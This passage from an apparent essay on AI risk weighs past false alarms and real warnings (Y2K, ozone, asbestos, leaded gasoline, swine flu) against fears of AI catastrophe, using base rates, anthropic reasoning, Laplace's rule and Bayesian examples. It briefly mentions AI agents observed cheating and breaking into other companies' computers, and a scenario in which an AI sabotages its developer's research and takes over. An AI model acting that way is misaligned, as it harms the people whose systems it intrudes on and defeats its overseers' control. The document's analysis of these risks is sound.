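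| Russia | Lower spending per person than in the United States; defense ministry skipped line-by-line checks of its software | Few |

The details about Russia's defense ministry come from Nextgov (1999), and those about Australia and Italy from *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had doubted the danger beforehand and argues that most of the money was wasted.

Tests show that the fault was real. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one factory forward to December 31, 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the system that recorded hours for the payroll failed. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its computerized systems would have stopped. Koskinen said in *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000) that if work had ended in early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened after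 the New Year holiday and banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed. Koskinen had run the repairs and Thomas had led a consulting firm's work on them, so both had reason to think the effort worthwhile. The tests are harder to dismiss because the organizations that ran them had to pay for the repairs.

The Y2K date fault was rare in machinery, the source of the worst fears. People had worried that chips inside elevators, power stations and aircraft would all fail at midnight. In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of such chips to fail. By the end of 1999 testing had reduced the estimate to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers and found that 10% used dates. About 4% of those had problems, or about three controllers in all, though even three can matter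 in a factory that has to cook food safely.

The mild outcome in Italy and Russia is the best evidence that the English-speaking countries overspent. Koskinen and the Senate committee replied that many countries relied less on digital equipment, switched to manual operation or put extra staff on duty, and had done more repairs in the last two months than outsiders realized. Some set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Multinational companies helped too. Motorola paid overtime to support staff who kept paging and radio networks in Italy running over the New Year, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

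Quiggin finds the point about technology absurd for a country like Italy, where computers were everywhere. If the usual account of the bug was right, countries with older computers should also have had more trouble. And Quiggin asks why Australia didn't rely on American research if late starters could.

Somebody had to do the research. Testing took about a year to establish that elevators were safe, and after that nobody else needed to check them. Italy's low spending was sensible partly because other countries had spent more. This doesn't justify everything the early starters did, since much of their money went on systems that could have waited, but the whole world could not have copied Italy.

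Poor reporting also makes the comparison less clear. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to discuss their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, even though reliable news services had reported some. Countries could hide small faults by not reporting them, but they could not hide a national blackout or a banking collapse.

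Quiggin also claimed that people could have known all this by mid-1999. Many computers were already handling dates in 2000, because they made forward calculations or because the 2000 financial year had begun. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, which implied nearly twice as many the following year. Quiggin argued that since no critical system had failed, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

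The absence of failures in 1999 did not rule out some in 2000. Seeing none in one year is statistically compatible with an expected number of up to about three, and therefore with five or six in 2000. Large organizations had also been making repairs for years, which partly explains why 1999 was quiet. But a handful of failures would be far less serious than the collapse some people expected. The quiet months of 1999 were good evidence against a catastrophe, but few people changed their minds because of them.

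Quiggin and Koskinen give the same reason for this. A manager who waited to fix faults until they appeared would have taken the blame for any breakdown, while nobody was likely to punish a manager for spending too much. Koskinen said that no company could have defended itself after a major failure by pointing to the money it had saved.

The two sides agree on more than the labels "false alarm" and "successful repair" suggest. In a discussion below his *Y2K*, written 25 years afterwards, Quiggin accepts that the repairs succeeded in large organizations whose essential systems depended on correct dates. Koskinen accepts that many smaller organizations got by with late, improvised fixes. They still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary, and nobody has measured it. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* points out that the Senate committee judged the effort justified without examining in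 depth whether the money was well spent.

### Warnings that proved right

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) endangered the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they were stable. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions regenerate it. They expected the ozone to decline gradually over many decades.

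The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and worldwide production continued. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic stations had fallen by about a third. The loss was far faster than any model had predicted, because the models had left out reactions on ice clouds. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and they have since phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty covers. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

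Ozone depletion is the clearest case in which action averted the harm. Scientists measured atmospheric chlorine rising before the Montreal Protocol and falling after it, while the Y2K repairs left no comparable record of what they had prevented. The ozone warning was also wrong in its details, because it underestimated the damage.

People were much slower to act on asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Britain introduced rules on dust the next year, but they covered only part of the industry, and asbestos use kept growing for decades. Researchers firmly linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and Britain banned it in 1999. The World Health Organization estimates that workplace exposure to asbestos still causes more than 200,000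 deaths a year worldwide, since the diseases can take decades to appear.

One unusually accurate forecast concerned leaded gasoline. In 1924 several workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive. The following year the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the public would be poisoned too gradually to notice, and that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government recognized the danger. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The United States did not begin to phase out lead until the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars. By one estimate, more than half of Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children.

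In both cases the harm was spread out, delayed and hard to trace to a particular product. Large, organized companies profited, while the people at risk were unorganized. Neither danger threatened to kill everyone, so there was time for evidence to accumulate.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The cases so far are famous ones, which are a poor guide to how often warnings are wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to be more systematic. They published their original analysis with Krayer von Krauss in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and gave a fuller account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

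Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the danger did not exist.

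| Their judgment | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| People raised an alarm, but no government acted | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Two of the four genuine false alarms were about food. The United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now think it did so through a process that is irrelevant to people. American regulators approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food for about twenty years, although the practice later proved safe for consumers. In a third case, the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned as severely as the year before, but the disease was less severe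 that year.

The most harmful case was the swine flu campaign of 1976. A new strain infected 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the program after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some had developed a rare illness that attacks the nerves. It struck roughly one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what people knew at the time, though they note that officials barely discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the disease spread.

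Hansen and Tickner judged only 32 of the 88 cases clearly real or clearly false, and the four false alarms are one in eight of those. The false alarms' share of all 88 cases, less than 5%, is therefore not the rate at which warnings prove false. Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out false alarms on which no government acted. They agree that the evidence does not support a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but they don't count that scare as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. The scare still led many British parents to refuse it. The same category of 11 cases includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, so counting all 11 as false would also be wrong.

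Some of the judgments are debatable too. Hansen and Tickner list the flavoring MSG as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration considers it safe for general use. The researchers acknowledge that others might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that anyone could try. Even so, the study is good evidence that people call warnings false too readily. Critics of regulation had supplied most of the examples, so one would expect the list to be full of false alarms, but it included acid rain, asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer, all of which were real.

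The European Environment Agency, which published the chapter, advises European governments and favors precaution, meaning action against a plausible danger before the proof is complete. By the agency's own account, only five of the 34 case studies in its two volumes on early warnings describe precautionary action. Most of the others are about warnings that people ignored. The editors chose those cases to learn from delay, so the collection can't show how often delay turns out to be the right decision. Hansen and Tickner's statement that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" goes further than their data, because they did not compare the total cost of the false alarms with that of the dangers people missed.

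The study's 88 cases are mostly chemicals, medicines, foods and pollution, and none was a prediction of human extinction. Regulators could study laboratory animals, count patients and change a mistaken rule. The study's definition of a false alarm also requires later evidence that the suspected activity was safe. That evidence can't exist yet for a machine nobody has built, such as Drexler's, so even a groundless fear of it could not have qualified.

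## How much that history can tell us about AI

People have predicted the end of civilization for at least a century, and so far they have been wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) uses that record to argue against the current fear of AI. After the First World War, in which armies had used poison gas on a large scale, Britain's prime minister and many others expected the next war to wipe out European civilization. Armies almost never used gas in the Second World War. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. The Cold War ended soon afterwards with almost no violence. Mueller writes that people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and are now alarmed about AI.

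*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places it after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

Others on the skeptics' side distrust the numbers. Recht calls the apparent rigor of charts and simulations an "illusory objectivity". In a 2018 essay, Pinker argued that a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for such an event only reflects how confident the forecaster feels, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Evan Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. She also gives his deadline as 2030, although he wrote "within the next decade", so her own article shows how easily such a figure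 is repeated without its original definition.

The argument is that alarms are much more common than catastrophes, and that attaching a percentage to a new alarm adds no evidence. On this view, someone who hears that AI may kill everyone should expect another false alarm unless there is good reason to think this one is different.

Mueller adds that today's forecasters have made themselves hard to refute. If humanity survives the decade, those who gave extinction a 10% chance can claim to have been "90 percent right". He has a point, since survival would be only weak evidence against their forecast. Suppose someone thinks a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 0.1% are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives, that person's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

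Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a way to test forecasters of AI catastrophe. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait, but nobody could check a forecast of human extinction after it came true. He is now part of a project in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters caused by AI, such as the loss of a thousand lives, whose outcomes people could check. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. A good record on small disasters would be a reason to take those figures more seriously, provided that large disasters have similar causes.

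### Which cases to count

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case to, and the base rate is how often a given outcome occurred in that set. AI belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates differ widely.

| Reference class | Record | Rate it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that humanity would soon end | None came true | Close to zero |
| Disputed health and environmental warnings that Hansen and Tickner judged clearly real or clearly false | 28 of 32 were real | 88% |
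| Mammal species | A typical one lasts about a million years | About 0.001% per decade |
| Other human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens* | All died out, for disputed reasons | 100%, over thousands of years |

The mammal figure comes from Pinker, who used it to put fears about technology in proportion. It describes species that never built anything that might replace them. The last row fits the view of superintelligence as a rival species, a comparison gradualists reject. The second row covers dangers whose effects scientists could measure.

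People often choose a reference class that reflects what they already believed about AI. Base rates are still worth considering, but a single one settles very little of the disagreement.

Counting false alarms is difficult even within one class. Mueller quotes warnings of another great war from Morgenthau, a diplomat, a historian and a 1982 best-seller. Those could be four false alarms or one danger that four people noticed, and the nuclear weapons still exist. The prediction about the next European war was wrong about gas, but the Second World War killed tens of millions of Europeans. Whether the prediction counts as a false alarm depends on how literally one reads "wiped out".

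### Nobody can look back on an extinction

The table's first row is also flawed because, however dangerous the past was, nobody would be alive to find human extinction in the record. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to argue that observers therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

To illustrate the model with made-up figures, suppose 100 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and people survive one eruption in ten. Fifty planets have no eruption, five have an eruption and survivors, and 45 have an eruption that kills everyone. Only five of the 55 planets that still have people, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Anyone on those 55 planets who took 9% as the risk of an eruption would greatly underestimate it.

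Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, applied this reasoning to events that destroy or sterilize whole planets. Life on Earth has lasted nearly 4 billion years, but they pointed out that such events could still strike a typical region of space every 10,000 years if Earth had simply been lucky. To estimate the rate without relying on Earth's luck, they used the date the planet formed. If these catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before anything destroyed their part of space. Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they calculated that a habitable planet suffers such a catastrophe at most about once in a billion years.

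Not everyone accepts that survival distorts the record. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it doesn't create the bias that comes from studying only survivors. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* compares survival to the color of the sky on a planet where that color is linked to past catastrophes. People under a blue sky may have an unusual history on average, but someone who already knows which catastrophes happened learns nothing more about the risk from the sky's color. On this view, someone who knows the history also learns nothing more about the risk from being alive.

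An example from the philosopher John Leslie also suggests that survival can be informative. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, a long history without extinction may be evidence of safety even though nobody could have observed the alternative.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated how much the dispute matters for natural risks. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping it out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they concluded that the true risk is almost certainly lower. Allowing for survivorship changes this bound very little in their simplest model. On a very dangerous planet,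 the few species that learned to study their past would mostly have done so quickly, so they would find only a short history behind them. The bias becomes severe if such a species always needs a long, nearly fixed time to develop, which the researchers consider implausible.

Who is right hardly matters for AI, because all these calculations apply only to dangers that have existed for a long time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced. Tegmark and Bostrom also exclude most human-made disasters. They make an exception for particle colliders, because evidence from cosmic rays let them put the annual risk below one in a trillion.

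AI training doesn't occur in nature, and people have lived with capable AI agents for only a few years. Even if those agents had carried a 10% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have had a 73% chance of surviving the first three years. The systems people fear most don't exist yet, so there is no record of humanity surviving them.

### Warnings that people act on

A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Pinker compares the programmers who fixed the Y2K bug to a salesman of elephant repellent who takes credit for the absence of elephants. The joke depends on everyone knowing that there were never any elephants, but after a real warning people often don't know whether the harm would have happened without the precautions.

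Suppose people raise 20 alarms, ten of them about real dangers, and avert nine of the ten. The record will contain one catastrophe in 20 alarms. Someone who concludes that 95% of alarms are false will be wrong, since half were true. The 5% is a fair estimate of how often catastrophe follows an alarm when people respond as they usually do, but it doesn't justify failing to respond.

Mueller comes close to this mistake. He quotes with approval a New York Times editorial's claim that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to", and offers the end of the Cold War as an example. This is a good reply to Morgenthau, who thought nothing could be done, but a weak one to Dario Amodei, who is asking for restraint. If restraint kept nuclear weapons from destroying civilization, the people who warned about them had identified a real danger.

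To tell a successful warning from a false one, we need to know what would have happened without the warning. The ozone measurements and the differences in Y2K spending between countries gave at least some evidence of that. We have no such comparison for AI yet. If the companies slow down and no takeover follows, the concerned camp will credit the slowdown and the doubters will say it was never needed. The companies could narrow that disagreement by publishing what they expect to happen without a safeguard, then testing isolated agents with and without it.

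### Illustration: 20 alarms and no catastrophe

Suppose someone sets all these problems aside, counts 20 past alarms and finds that none ended in catastrophe. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this sort of case. If something has happened *s* times in *n* tries, the probability that it happens next time is:

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

With no catastrophes in 20 alarms, this gives a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, that the next alarm will end in catastrophe. Few people would board an aircraft with a 4.5% chance of crashing, so 20 false alarms in a row offer only limited reassurance.

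But the rule starts by assuming that every rate of catastrophe, from never to always, is equally likely. This is like adding one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary false alarm to the record before counting. Someone who thinks catastrophes are much rarer might add one imaginary catastrophe and 999 imaginary false alarms instead.

| Record | Imaginary cases added | Probability for the next alarm |
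|---|---|---|
| 0 catastrophes in 5 alarms | 1 catastrophe, 1 false alarm | 1 in 7 (14%) |
| 0 in 20 | 1 catastrophe, 1 false alarm | 1 in 22 (4.5%) |
| 1 in 20 | 1 catastrophe, 1 false alarm | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| 0 in 100 | 1 catastrophe, 1 false alarm | 1 in 102 (1%) |
| 0 in 20 | 1 catastrophe, 999 false alarms | 1 in 1,020 (0.1%) |

In the last row, the 20 real alarms only moved the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,020, so the result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule also treats every alarm as equally relevant, so a mistaken forecast about gold reserves counts as much as Edward Teller's fear about the atmosphere. And if "catastrophe" means extinction, *s* could only have been zero.

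### Illustration: what an expert alarm adds

Counting past alarms also does not account for the possibility that experts raise them more often when the danger is real. Suppose experts examine 1,000 possible dangers, of which ten are real. They raise the alarm about nine of the real ones (90%) and 99 of the others (10%). Of the 108 alarms, nine are true, or about 8%, compared with 1% of all the possible dangers examined.

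Most alarms in this example are false, as Mueller would expect, but hearing one should raise a person's estimate of the danger from 1% to about 8%. The result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Probability before the alarm | Real dangers that set off an alarm | Unreal dangers that set off an alarm | Probability after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
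| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 1% |

The last row describes experts who raise the alarm about nearly everything. Their warning provides no evidence, so the probability stays at 1%. A history of false alarms can therefore make a new warning worthless, but it can't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Doubters still need some other argument for starting with a low probability.

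Nobody has measured any of these inputs for AI. AI researchers also disagree with one another, unlike the experts in the example, and divided expert opinion is weaker evidence of danger than a consensus would be.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The rate of false alarms depends partly on who raises them. CFC manufacturers disputed the warnings about the ozone layer, while the heads of AI companies warn about their own products. Their warnings may seem unusually reliable because the builders know the technology best.

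The earlier cases don't show that people who build a technology are better judges of its dangers. Teller, Paul Berg and Eric Drexler all worked on or promoted the technologies they worried about. Teller's fear was mistaken, Berg's was mostly mistaken, and Drexler's remains untested. The people who warned about CFCs, asbestos and leaded gasoline were outside those industries, and they were right. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators. Six cases are too few to support that claim either, but they do show that a builder's warning needs checking like anyone else's.

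AI differs most from the earlier cases in how hard the danger is to check. Physicists could rule out Teller's fear by calculation because they had a sound theory of heat and radiation. Nobody has an equation that predicts what aims training will give an AI system. The model of accelerating research comes closest, but it covers how fast AI systems would improve rather than their aims. Ozone chemists lacked a complete theory too, but they could name the reactions they feared and measure the gases. AI researchers can watch agents cheat and break into other companies' computers, but they still disagree about whether such behavior would grow into a takeover.

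Without a theory, the alarm will probably stay unresolved for longer than Teller's did, and people will have to decide what to do before they know whether it was justified. The lack of a theory doesn't make the danger more likely.

Recht worries about who will make that decision. He cites the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who calls quantified risk assessments "technologies of hubris" because they turn a choice that affects everyone into a technical matter for a few experts. He also cites Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that more science rarely ends a political dispute, since scientists who want to disagree will respond to each new finding by calling for more research. The eight-week debate of 2023 fits Sarewitz's account because it barely changed anyone's estimate, but a calculation largely ended the dispute over the atmosphere.

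Recht's other complaint is that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts". They collect what engineers and executives say they intend to build, and investors are giving those companies trillions of dollars to build it. This weakens the comparison with the famines Paul Ehrlich predicted, which nobody was trying to cause. A prediction that rich companies will achieve what they are working toward is more likely to come true than a prediction of an accident. This reasoning applies only to the machines' abilities. Recht suspects that technologists want a machine god even if it kills everyone, but no company has announced a plan for its AI to sabotage the company's research, as happens in *AI 2027*.

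### Rutherford's moonshine

Experts have also been too quick to rule things out. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because most of the particles that physicists fired at atoms missed the nucleus, and the experiments therefore used far more energy than they released.

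The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and soon thought of a way around the problem. If a nucleus released two neutrons after absorbing one, those two could strike other nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in late 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than 12 years after Rutherford spoke.

Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but his conclusion didn't hold for one he didn't know about. Similarly, Yann LeCun may be right about the limits of language models, but someone might find a method without those limits, and he is looking for one himself. Alexander traces Pinker's underestimates of AI to 2019, when the best-known language model was GPT-2.

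Still, people remember Rutherford's remark because it was wrong. Physicists have also dismissed many designs for perpetual motion machines, and they were right every time. A collection of foolish dismissals is as selective as Mueller's collection of foolish prophecies. Rutherford's error was also about whether a technology was possible. Whether it would end the world is a separate question, and atomic energy turned out to be possible without igniting the atmosphere.

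### The price of a false alarm

Pinker argues that acting on every alarm is dangerous because false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons was used to justify the 2003 invasion.

In both examples, people feared an enemy and responded by arming or attacking. The closest parallel in AI is the fear that a rival country will reach superintelligence first, which people usually cite as a reason to go faster. Slowing down can do harm too, but how much depends heavily on the measure. If the danger is imaginary, a six-week delay or an outside evaluator wastes some money, while a permanent worldwide ban could deprive people of new medicines for generations.

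The second illustration allows a rough comparison between the losses from responding to alarms and the losses from catastrophes. People who responded to all 108 alarms would do so needlessly 99 times. If every response worked, this would still be worthwhile as long as a catastrophe caused more than 12 times as much loss as a response. If only half the responses worked, it would have to cause more than 24 times as much. Precautions that sacrifice little easily pass that test when the danger is the death of everyone. Those that sacrifice a lot might pass too, but only if they work and don't create a comparable danger of their own.

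Pinker also says that people can worry about only so much, and that adding exotic scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities" dilutes the urgency of climate change and nuclear war. That may be a good reason to give low priority to a danger whose probability is minuscule, but if the probability is unknown, research is needed to find out what priority it deserves.

He also fears that people who think humanity is doomed will stop trying to save it. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that they had to focus on looking after themselves and the people they loved. The survey doesn't show that warnings caused this attitude, since people who are already pessimistic may be more likely to expect disaster. If warnings do cause it, the concerned camp has more reason than anyone to avoid presenting disaster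 as inevitable, because its proposals need public support.
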